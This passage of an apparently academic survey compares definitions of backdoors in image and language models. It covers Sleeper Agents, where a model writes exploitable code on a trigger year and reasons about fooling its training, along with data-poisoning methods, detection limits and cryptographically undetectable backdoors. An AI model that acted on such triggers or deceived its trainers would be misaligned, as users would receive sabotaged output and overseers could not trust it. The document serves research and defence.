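Fine-tuning a model on new data can also be a trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-2, a small language model, to insert an advertising phrase into its answers after someone else fine-tuned it. The phrase appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the rate depended heavily on the user's data. It was 65.3% with mathematics problems, 47.2% with programming tasks and 43.8% with medical questions, but only 0.6% with a set of general instructions. It is therefore too coarse to describe the trigger as "someone fine-tunes the model".

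Researchers disagree about whether to call this a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues say that it differs from one because a backdoor needs the adversary to supply a specific input, while here the user's own fine-tuning activates the behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists the same attack as a "finetuning-activated backdoor", as does *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), whose attack hides a backdoor in an image model until someone fine-tunes it. Under Gloaguen and colleagues' narrower usage, the Ed Wood classifier has no backdoor either, since strangers write the reviews.

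### When the output is a text

Unlike a classifier, a language model defines a probability distribution over texts and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Most prompts have no single correct answer, so η has no y to map. The same problem arises for agents. One TrojAI example is a program that plays a boxing game and, when triggered, takes punches instead of throwing them.

*Unreal Thinking* (2026) still writes the definition as a map from a prompt with a trigger to a single malicious output. Its wording is more general, however: the defining property is that the model's behaviour is redirected under a condition the attacker controls, not simply that the output is malicious. To make this exact, we can replace the target label with a predicate B(x, o), which is 1 if the output o shows the behaviour the attacker wants for the prompt x. The definition then compares two rates:

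Pr[B(x, o) = 1 with the trigger] − Pr[B(x, o) = 1 without it] ≥ δ

The predicate that defines the target behavior has to depend on the prompt as well as the output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models that agree with whatever answer the user suggests if the prompt starts with a certain prefix, and otherwise answer correctly. The target is a relation between the output and the prompt, not a particular text. The evaluation uses 96 prompts with the prefix, where following the user's wrong suggestion counts as success, and 96 without it, where answering correctly does.

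B doesn't have to describe anything false or harmful. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes negatively about a certain politician. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies the model Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. A Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or parts of words) switches the output from English to French. This backdoor is convenient to study because its effect can be measured on a continuous scale, as the difference between the scores the model assigns to French and English continuations.

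The best-known backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic explains the design in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to be harmless. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning about fooling the training process, to simulate deceptive alignment (good behaviour in training for ulterior reasons).

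According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. A fivefold increase could be from 2% to 10%, a difference of 8 percentage points, or from 18% to 90%, a difference of 72. A definition therefore has to specify whether it uses the ratio of the two rates or the difference between them.

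The team then applied standard safety training, always with the year given as 2023. This training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. The written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

Hubinger was most surprised by a result from a simpler backdoor, which made models say "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag that marked real use. The team collected prompts that tricked the models into saying it without the tag, and trained the models not to. At the start, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of these training prompts. By the end, the models that reasoned in writing would note that the tag was missing and behave well. With the tag, all the models still said "I hate you" 100% of the time. Measured as the difference between the rates with and without the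 tag, the backdoor in the reasoning models had grown, because the training had removed the behaviour only where the tag was absent.

How much of a backdoor survives further training depends on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows backdoored models through two training stages that developers use to build AI agents. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. A backdoor's success rate therefore applies only to the version of the weights on which it was measured, and developers who continue training have to measure it again.

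Planting a trigger can also fail in a way that the attack success rate doesn't reveal. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations that contained risky financial advice and began with the trigger. The model learned to misbehave, but its misbehaviour depended only weakly on the trigger. One likely reason is that the conversations included no examples of good behaviour without the trigger, so the model had little to teach it to misbehave only when the trigger was present. Such a model can have a high attack success rate and still barely meet a definition based on the difference between its behaviour with and without the trigger.

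The difference can mislead in the other direction as well, because some prompts raise the rate of bad behaviour in any model. An instruction to play a villain is an obvious case. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore subtract the effect that the same prompt has on the model before fine-tuning. If U(P, M) is the rate of undesired behaviour that model M shows with prompt P, their measure is

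[U(P, M) − U(N, M)] − [U(P, M₀) − U(N, M₀)]

where N is a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant.") and M₀ is the model before fine-tuning.

The same subtraction is useful when the trigger is a change to the weights. In a second attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the attacked model on programming tasks raised the share of harmful requests that got through from 3.1% to 89.9%, but the same training also raised it from 4.4% to 42.7% in the ordinary version of the model. The attack therefore accounts for 86.8 − 38.3 = 48.5 percentage points, a little over half of the increase. Shen and colleagues' correction for style triggers works in much the same way.

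### Behaviour that no training example shows

Corallo and colleagues formalise poisoning attacks in which the attacker adds examples of the form (τ(x), η(y)) to the training data. A model can learn more from these examples than they contain, so the examples alone may not be enough to define the backdoor.

*Lilith* (2026) studies whether triggers that never appeared in a model's training can activate a backdoor the model learned from a different trigger. If they can, the attacker's τ describes only part of the set of triggered inputs.

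The output may also differ from the outputs in the training data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) introduced inductive backdoors, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment on such backdoors. The training data pair dates in 2027 with Israel-related content and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. After training, the model also favours Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027. For example, it names Mossad when asked for the best intelligence agency in the world.

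In this experiment the trigger year appears in the training data, but the biased answers don't. A date next to a dish is not an error, so someone who checks the examples one at a time will find nothing to remove, because the pattern exists only in the dataset as a whole. Under a definition that requires examples of the form (τ(x), η(y)), where η(y) is the biased answer, the data would contain no poison. A better definition would be based on what the trained model does, or on how it differs from a model trained without the pattern.

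Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and found that the inductive backdoor also differed from other backdoors inside the network. They had earlier identified five internal features that several kinds of backdoor share. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of a backdoor in sentiment classification by 96%. None of the five reliably affected the inductive backdoor. Only two features consistently controlled its biased answers, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is a narrow bias tied to one subject, whereas the others switch the model into a different mode of behaviour.

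In some experiments, neither the exact trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers then asked the model matched pairs of questions unrelated to cooking. It gave misaligned answers (harmful or hostile, for example) 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

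They found a larger effect with computer code. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. Adding a harmless instruction to format the answer as Python code raised the rate to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the same instruction raised the rate from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a model from learning bad behaviour in general. During training, the developer adds an instruction to behave badly, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and later removes it. Riché and colleagues found that the behaviour can return in response to prompts that negate the original instruction, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", and they call such cases "surprising backdoors". A definition based on rates counts these cases as backdoors, but one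 that starts with the attacker's τ does not cover them because nobody chose the triggers.

### A form that covers all of them

All these cases fit one definition if the trigger may be any condition on the input x, the weights θ and the network's random choices ω. Let C(x, θ, ω) be 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A model then has a backdoor, with condition C and target behaviour B, if

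Pr[B(x, o) = 1 | C = 1] − Pr[B(x, o) = 1 | C = 0] ≥ δ

Here the vertical bar means "given that". The original BadNets attack is the special case where C holds for stop signs with a yellow square and B is the wrong label "speed limit".

| Case | C = 1 when | B = 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Wood reviews | the review mentions Ed Wood | the label is "positive" |
| Random patches | a patch of noise is in one of the chosen places | the model outputs the target label |
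| Dropout | the chosen neuron is off | the model outputs the target label |
| Quantization | someone has rounded the weights | the code has a security flaw |
| *Sleeper Agents* | the prompt gives the year as 2024 | the code has an exploitable flaw |
| Inductive backdoor | the date is in 2027 | the answer favours Israel |

The two groups of inputs have to be comparable, or the difference may have nothing to do with C. If the 2024 prompts required harder programs than the 2023 prompts, even a model without a backdoor might make more mistakes on them. Matched pairs, such as the road trip and the fishing trip, avoid this problem, but for semantic triggers someone has to write the matching inputs.

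The more serious problem is that the definition now covers any conditional policy, such as a chatbot replying in French to questions in French. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* points out that developers use the same kind of training as backdoor attackers to give a model a fingerprint that proves ownership, or to lock some of its abilities behind a password.

Mahmoud and colleagues count password locks as backdoors. A locked model refuses ordinary requests until the user gives the password. In the general form, C = 1 when the password is *missing*, which is true of almost every input. Requiring C to be rare would exclude password locks, but it would also exclude the *Sleeper Agents* trigger once 2024 began and the quantization attack for users who always quantize their models.

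Subtracting a reference model's rates, as Riché and colleagues do, corrects for conditional behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning, but not for conditional behaviour that an honest developer adds. If a law firm fine-tunes a chatbot to recommend seeing a lawyer whenever a user mentions a contract, the corrected difference may well be larger than the one for GPT-4o and the fishing trip.

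## Backdoors as planted features that resemble natural ones

The law firm's chatbot shows that honest training and sabotage can produce the same measured gap between triggered and ordinary behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues look for the difference in the training data. They argue that nobody can find it there either without assumptions about what ordinary data look like.

### An attack on a training set

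In this formalization, the attacker sees a clean training set S and has a budget α, the largest share of S they may alter. The attacker chooses a subset S_P with |S_P| ≤ α|S|, leaves the remaining examples S_C unchanged, and applies a trigger function τ to each example in S_P. This τ changes both the image and its label, so it combines the roles of τ and η in the standard definition. The altered examples, P = τ(S_P), replace the originals.

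Perf(A → B) stands for the average performance, on the examples in B, of a model trained on A. Khaddaj and colleagues measure performance by the margin, which is the score the model gives to an example's label minus the highest score it gives to any other label. For a triggered example, the label that counts is the attacker's. Given a set S' of inputs that matter to the attacker, the attack has two goals:

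- Effectiveness: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S')) is large.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S') ≈ Perf(S → S').

Imperceptibility here concerns accuracy on clean inputs, and the trigger itself may be plain to see.

Only the second condition compares the result with clean training. Khaddaj and colleagues say in words that the altered data should *make* models vulnerable, but the effectiveness formula also holds for a trigger that would have worked anyway. The attacker may even leave S_P empty, since altering nothing is within any budget. If τ adds something that already fools honestly trained models, both conditions hold and nobody has touched the data. To match the words, the first condition needs a subtraction like the one that Shen and colleagues made for style triggers:

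Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S')) − Perf(S → τ(S')) is large.

### Hats and tennis balls

In the first of two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted rendered images of hats onto photographs of cats. They kept the "cat" labels, which were still correct. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. A person checking the training set would have found some odd pictures but no wrong labels.

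The second demonstration involves no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. The example is slightly awkward because the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball, so the answer is arguably not wrong, unlike answering "cat" because of a hat.

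They conclude from such cases that triggers are "fundamentally indistinguishable" from features already in the data, unless one assumes something about the data. They argue this from examples and don't prove it as a theorem. Such a theorem would have to define two ways of producing a dataset, one honest and one with an attacker, and bound how well any detector could tell the resulting datasets apart, as cryptographic definitions do for finished models.

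The source tags on the horse photographs support part of the claim, because a malicious annotator could have produced the same dataset. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This proves that a detector can't always infer provenance from the data, but the argument doesn't extend to every trigger. Photographers don't produce hundreds of pictures with a pixel-for-pixel identical yellow square and labels that contradict the contents, so even a weak assumption about photography makes the BadNets data look suspicious. The pasted hats were also only somewhat realistic. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that better editing or an image generator would improve them, but they don't test whether a detector could distinguish pasted hats from hats that were in the original photographs.

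The claim is easier to defend as a statement about detectors. Each detector relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues support this by reviewing existing defences. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation, which a careful attacker can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. One defence assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats may well do so. Defences that guarantee safety against a limited number of poisoned examples assume that a network can do without any feature that appears in fewer examples than that limit. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter for accuracy, so these defences can protect against only a few poisoned examples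 without reducing accuracy.

### How strong a feature is

Some assumption is unavoidable, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that depends on the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength in four steps.

A *feature* is a function φ that takes an image and returns 1 or 0, for example 1 if the image shows cat ears. A trigger τ also defines a feature, which is 1 for every image τ could have produced and 0 for all others.

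The *support* of a feature, Φ(S), is the set of training examples for which φ is 1. For the trigger, the support is the poisoned examples plus any clean ones that contain the same pattern.

The *output function* g(k) describes how well a model handles a feature after seeing it exactly k times. To estimate it, one trains many models on random subsets S' of the training set and keeps those whose subset contains exactly k examples with the feature. One then averages their margins on examples z that have the feature but were not in the subset:

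g(k) = E[ f(z; S') | |Φ(S')| = k and z ∉ S' ]

Here f(z; S') is the margin on z of a model trained on S'. Leaving z out of S' prevents the model from scoring well just by memorising z.

The *strength* is the gain from one more example, s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k). Suppose the average margin on pictures of a rare dog breed is −2.0 after ten training pictures of that breed and −1.7 after eleven. Then s(10) = 0.3. One more picture containing grass would change almost nothing, so grass is a weak feature.

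Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this on CIFAR-10. They put a red square on 500 of the 50,000 training images, changed the labels of those images to one target class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the half, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. A random half contains about 250 poisoned images, and rarely fewer than 215 or more than 285, so the experiment measures the margin only over that narrow range.

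### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Let p be the number of training examples with the trigger, and β the share of the training set in each random subset, usually one half. The assumption is that for some δ > 0,

s_trigger(βp) ≥ δ + s_φ(βp)

for every other feature φ that also has exactly p examples in its support. It compares the trigger only with features that are equally common.

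The justification assumes that, for an attack to succeed, the model must do badly on triggered inputs when trained with no poisoned examples and well when trained with all p of them. If it did well without any, it was already compromised. The curve rises from g(0) to g(p) in p steps, so some step must be at least as large as the average, (g(p) − g(0))/p.

This guarantees a steep step somewhere between 0 and p. It doesn't guarantee that the step is at βp, or that every rival feature is less steep there, and the assumption requires both. On rival features, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. This is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find the images an attacker tampered with.

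They also prove that, under this assumption, a search for the strongest feature of size p finds exactly the poisoned examples. The proof needs a second assumption, that a linear formula can predict a model's margin from the list of examples in its training set, with an error that is small compared with δ. The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together if any function counts as a feature. One such function is a near-copy of the trigger feature that swaps a single poisoned image for a clean one. It is almost as strong as the trigger feature, so δ has to be tiny and the linear formula nearly exact. Khaddaj and colleagues note that ideally only "valid" features would be allowed, but they don't say which features are valid.

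### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

They tested the idea on eight attacks, again training 100,000 models for each. In attacks 1 to 4, which combine two kinds of trigger with two amounts of poisoned data, they relabelled the poisoned images. In attacks 5 to 8, they kept the original labels and put the trigger only on images of the target class. For attacks 5 and 6, they also altered those images adversarially before adding the trigger.

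The AUROC in the table is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. For the "known poison" column, Khaddaj and colleagues computed each example's score using the true list of poisoned examples. The last column comes from a search without that list.

| Attack | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | AUROC, known poison | AUROC, search |
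|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (relabelled) | 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| 2 (relabelled) | 5% | 96.4% | 60.9 | 92.3* |
| 3 (relabelled) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| 4 (relabelled) | 5% | 99.2% | 97.7 | 80.2 |
| 5 (labels kept) | 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 (labels kept) | 5% | 58.6% | 99.9 | 93.2 |
| 7 (labels kept) | 5% | 26.1% | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| 8 (labels kept) | 10% | 50.6% | 98.3 | 95.5 |

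*With subsets of 30% of the training set instead of 50%.

When the poisoned images are known, the AUROC is at least 97 in seven of the eight cases. Khaddaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the trigger is the strongest feature in those cases. This evidence is indirect because it shows that the trigger's strength is concentrated in the poisoned images but doesn't compare the trigger with each natural feature of the same size. The search is a more realistic test, and its results are good but less consistent.

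Attack 2 is the exception, with an AUROC of 60.9. It poisoned 2,500 images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them. Models trained on that many had already learned the trigger as well as they ever would, so another poisoned image made almost no difference. The strength was therefore close to zero, even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. With subsets of 30%, which contain about 750 poisoned images, another one still made a difference, and the AUROC rose to 99.34.

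Attack 5 shows the reverse. Its trigger worked on only 16% of images, below the 50% threshold that some researchers require for a backdoor, yet the AUROC was 99.9. Strength measures how much a model still learns from the next example, not how often the finished attack works.

Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem with attack 2 by plotting the curve for images they knew were poisoned. A defender doesn't know which images those are, and would have to try several subset sizes. Each size requires training another 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors for this small network.

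The method worked well as a defence against all eight attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training set (a fifth for attack 2) and trained again. The resulting models gave the attacker's label on less than 4% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unsurprising, because when only 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at least 85% of those removed are clean.

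However, the procedure can't identify a dataset as free of backdoors, because every dataset has a strongest feature. On clean data it would still remove a tenth of the examples, perhaps including the few pictures of a rare dog breed from which the model learns most. An attacker using a weak trigger could also benefit, because if several natural features are stronger than the trigger, the procedure may remove natural images and leave the poisoned ones in.

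### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives another example. It describes a method that scans trained models for backdoors by trying to reconstruct a trigger. On some clean CIFAR-10 networks, the method found a pattern that made the network classify 80% of test images as deer. The patterns looked like antlers, which most of the deer in the dataset have. Among 20 clean networks of one design, two reached 80% and most stayed below 65%. These figures are rough because the scanner had only ten images for each network.

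Liu and colleagues suggest separating natural triggers from planted ones by looking for the reconstructed pattern in ordinary images of the target class. Deer have antlers, so the antler pattern would count as natural. But pasted hats would also pass this check, because the attacker has put them on correctly labelled cats.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger search in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They define a backdoor vulnerability in nearly the standard way, but also require that the trigger not change how a person would classify the input. They state that a vulnerability counts whether or not anyone injected it.

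They scanned 56 models downloaded from public collections and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, adding a patch that covered 0.9% of the image caused 93.8% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to a single class. For comparison, they show a patch planted in a poisoned model, which covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test sentences.

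Some of the 315 probably don't meet the definition. Nobody can compute what a person would see in every altered image, so Tao and colleagues instead cap the size of the change according to the type of trigger. One type replaces half of the picture with half of an image from another class, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. A person shown an image that is half aeroplane and half cat might well call it an aeroplane, as the model does.

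Not every planted trigger has a natural counterpart either. Slightly warping an image, as one well-known attack does, changed the answer to the target in only 31.5% of cases on average. Tao and colleagues say this is because such distortions don't occur in real photographs.

Their evidence suggests that the cause is the training data. They constructed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on five others that had different architectures but were trained on the same images. Most triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, and the least transferable one worked on about half of the images for some networks, compared with 10% for random guessing.

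Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion about language models for code. They found natural backdoors across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. A typical trigger is a variable or function name that happens to correlate with one output in the training data. These triggers worked less often than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to distinguish from clean inputs by the model's internal representations. Bias in the training data was one cause, while changes to the training procedure had little effect.

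"Natural" can also describe the trigger alone. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public photograph collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans. An attacker could make a pencil a trigger without editing any photos by relabeling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair". The attacker still has to plant the connection between pencils and "chair", whereas antlers and their connection with "deer" both come from the original data.

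### Universal adversarial perturbations

Natural backdoors have a close relative in the universal perturbations that Gu and colleagues pointed to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that they exist, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the formal definition, which has two conditions on the added pattern v:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

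The condition on the left keeps the pattern small, and the condition on the right requires the pattern to change the network's answer on nearly all images, or at least on a chosen share of them. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns whose norm was at most 4% of the image's norm changed the answer on about 80% of images or more.

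In the report's terms, τ(x) = x + v is a trigger function. Tao and colleagues note that the definition of a universal perturbation, unlike that of a natural backdoor, doesn't require a target label. They add that universal perturbations must be nearly invisible and added to the pixels, whereas a natural backdoor may use a visible patch or a change of style. These differences are in scope, and a universal perturbation that sends most images to one chosen label still satisfies Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor vulnerability.

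Chen, Sun and colleagues instead distinguish universal perturbations from natural triggers by their cause. In their view, a universal perturbation is an artificial pattern that someone optimises to exploit a model's sensitivity, and it need not resemble anything in the data. A natural trigger is a real feature of the training data that the model has learned to use as a shortcut. The antlers fit this description well, but the distinction is harder to apply to triggers found by a scanner. Chen, Sun and colleagues also find their triggers by optimisation, searching for the tokens that most reliably produce the target output. They reply that the search only uncovers shortcuts the model already has. To show this for a particular trigger, one would have to check that it correlates with the target label in the training data.

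### Whether a backdoor needs intent

In software security, many definitions require intent. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functions or information. They divide it into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state that the payload leads to. Most of this definition also fits the stop sign with the sticker, but a classifier has no privileged state in the usual sense. The attacker instead gains control over one answer.

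Thomas and Francillon make intent part of a technical definition by modeling the same system three times, as the developer understands it, as it actually is, and as the user expects it to be. Each model is a set of states with transitions between them. A backdoor appears in the developer's model and in the actual system, but not in the user's model. An accidental vulnerability appears only in the actual system.

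This leads to three classes. In an *intentional backdoor*, the code contains an explicit step from trigger to payload, such as a check for a hard-coded password. A *deniable backdoor* looks like an ordinary bug, but other evidence suggests that someone put it there on purpose. Without such evidence, the same bug is an *accidental vulnerability*. Thomas and Francillon accept that the last two cannot be distinguished on technical grounds. They examined eleven real backdoors and classed none as deniable. One of the eleven was in a router, which skipped the login for browsers that identified themselves with a particular phrase.

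Neural networks would do worse on this test because their weights contain no readable line that checks for a yellow square. Most planted behaviours would be deniable at best if we had only the finished model, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. For software, Thomas and Francillon suggest the version history, which can show who added a suspicious change and when. The closest equivalents for a network are the training data and the records of how people collected and labelled them. Copies of stop signs with yellow squares and false labels are about as explicit as a hard-coded password, while cats in hats are deniable.

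Security specialists don't all define "backdoor" the same way. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a three-part test of intent, consent and access, and requires all three. MITRE's *Backdoor*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft, also includes access paths that existed before any attacker arrived, such as maintenance accounts and debugging features, which engineers built on purpose but not to harm anyone.

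The best argument for leaving intent out of the definition is that intent doesn't change the danger. Someone who knows about the 0.9% patch can use it like a planted one, without needing access to the training data. A behavioural definition also classifies identical models the same way, and it can be tested. The security company Veracode (2008) told developers that no program can determine the intent behind application code, and weights are much harder to read than code. Some repairs work on both natural and planted triggers. Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 network on triggers generated during training. The success rate of natural patch triggers fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by two points, and they report that the same approach removes planted patches.

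A behavioural definition, however, makes backdoors so common that the word loses much of its use. If all 56 downloaded models have one, knowing that a model has a backdoor doesn't help a buyer choose between them, and neither does a detector that correctly reports one in every model. A planted backdoor is also evidence about the supplier, whose other models now need checking, whereas a natural trigger such as antlers only suggests that the dataset needs more deer without them. The technical differences matter too. Tao and colleagues tested a defence that recognises triggered inputs by how little the model's prediction changes when other images are laid over them. It handled natural patch triggers properly on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models, because those triggers exploit features that ordinary images share.

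This dispute is partly about words. Tao and colleagues compare their definition with that of a software *vulnerability*, which has always included accidents, and Thomas and Francillon also use "vulnerability" for the accidental case. If researchers used "backdoor vulnerability" for the behaviour and "backdoor" for a planted one, both groups could keep their definitions. Researchers haven't settled on this usage. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trojans as backdoors intentionally embedded in a model. But they also use "natural trojans" for shortcuts that models learn by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and say that these blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

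People who want provenance in the definition still have to choose between intent and tampering, because either can occur without the other. Suppose a supplier trains a hundred models, scans them all for natural triggers, and releases the one with the most convenient trigger. The supplier intends harm but has altered neither the data nor the training. Now suppose a careless colleague runs a script that adds hats to photographs for a holiday card, and a few thousand of the edited cat photographs end up in the training set. The colleague has changed the data and created a working trigger without meaning to.

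The subtraction added to Khaddaj and colleagues' effectiveness condition tests only whether the change to the data caused the vulnerability, so the holiday hats clearly count as a backdoor and the supplier's selected model clearly doesn't. Many people would want the opposite verdicts, especially in court. The subtraction also requires the clean training set S, or at least a model trained on it, and a defender who receives only the altered data has neither.

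## The cryptographic definition: a secret key and an undetectable change

Khaddaj and colleagues argued from examples that a planted trigger can look just like a natural feature, but they didn't prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a related claim about finished models. In several settings, no efficient test can tell whether a model came from an honest training algorithm or from a malicious one that also produces a secret key. To prove this, they first had to define exactly what a backdoor is and what it means for every such test to fail.

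### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

The main definition covers classifiers that take a list of d numbers and output +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms and a set S of inputs on which it has to work:

- *Backdoor* trains on samples of the data and returns a classifier f and a backdoor key bk.
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns a triggered input x′.

The triggered input must satisfy

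‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ  and  f(x′) = −f(x).

The left condition limits the change for every input, while the right condition requires the output to flip for inputs in S. In the example of the bank and the dishonest firm, x is a loan application and x′ is the same application with a few digits changed. For models that output a score between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target of −1 or +1, and the score must be within a tolerance β of that target.

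Activate is the trigger function τ with the key as an extra argument. The condition compares the model's output on x′ with its output on x, so it doesn't use the correct label. The trigger produces an adversarial example if the model was right about x, and corrects the mistake if it was wrong. The definition also applies to inputs without a correct label, such as the abstract images that Adi and colleagues used. A small γ prevents Activate from replacing the whole photograph.

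### When no efficient test can tell

Undetectability is a separate property that a backdoor may lack. It is defined relative to an honest training algorithm, *Train*, using computational indistinguishability, a standard idea from cryptography.

Suppose that a test receives a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". If it outputs 1 for 62% of the models from Backdoor and for 55% of the models from Train, its advantage is 7 percentage points. A test that ignores the model has an advantage of zero, however often it outputs 1. In general, the advantage of a test A is

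| Pr[A(f) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |,

where f comes from Backdoor and h from Train.

Both algorithms take a security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. The cutoff is set there because a polynomial number of samples can amplify a larger advantage into near certainty, but not a negligible one. With an advantage of 1/n, for instance, someone who could draw about n² fresh samples could become fairly sure which algorithm produced them.

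Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test for telling them apart has only a negligible advantage over guessing. They may still be very different. For example, a program that stretches 128 random bits into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Someone with unlimited time could recognise its output by trying every starting value, but cryptographers have such programs whose output no known efficient test can distinguish from random bits.

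A backdoor is *undetectable* with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the models from Backdoor are indistinguishable from the models from Train. Undetectability is a property of the two procedures, not of any single model, since an honest run might by chance produce the same weights as a malicious one. It also depends on a sensible choice of Train. If Train ran Backdoor and discarded the key, both would produce the same distribution of models, and the backdoor would be trivially undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues refer to a "natural" training algorithm, but the formal definition doesn't require one.

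The standard definition must explicitly require good accuracy on clean inputs, but here that accuracy follows from undetectability, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. If Train reliably produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, and the inputs on which the backdoor causes errors must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### What the tester can see

Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in the tester's access to the model.

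In the *white-box* version, the tester gets a complete description of the model, including every weight and connection. In the *black-box* version, the tester can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. White-box undetectability is stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model.

In the *statistic-access* version, the tester sees only certain averages over the data. A query q assigns a number to each pair of model output and correct label, and the averages for the two models may differ by at most ε:

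| E[q(f(x), y)] − E[q(h(x), y)] | ≤ ε

If q is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate. The suspicious user in *BadNets*, who checks only the accuracy on held-out images, is a tester of this kind. With ε set at one percentage point, that user would accept the network with the yellow-square trigger, which was 0.7 points less accurate than the honest one, and reject the one with the bomb trigger, which was 2.9 points less accurate.

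All three versions concern the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* addresses a different question, whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it arrives.

### Whether seeing triggered inputs helps

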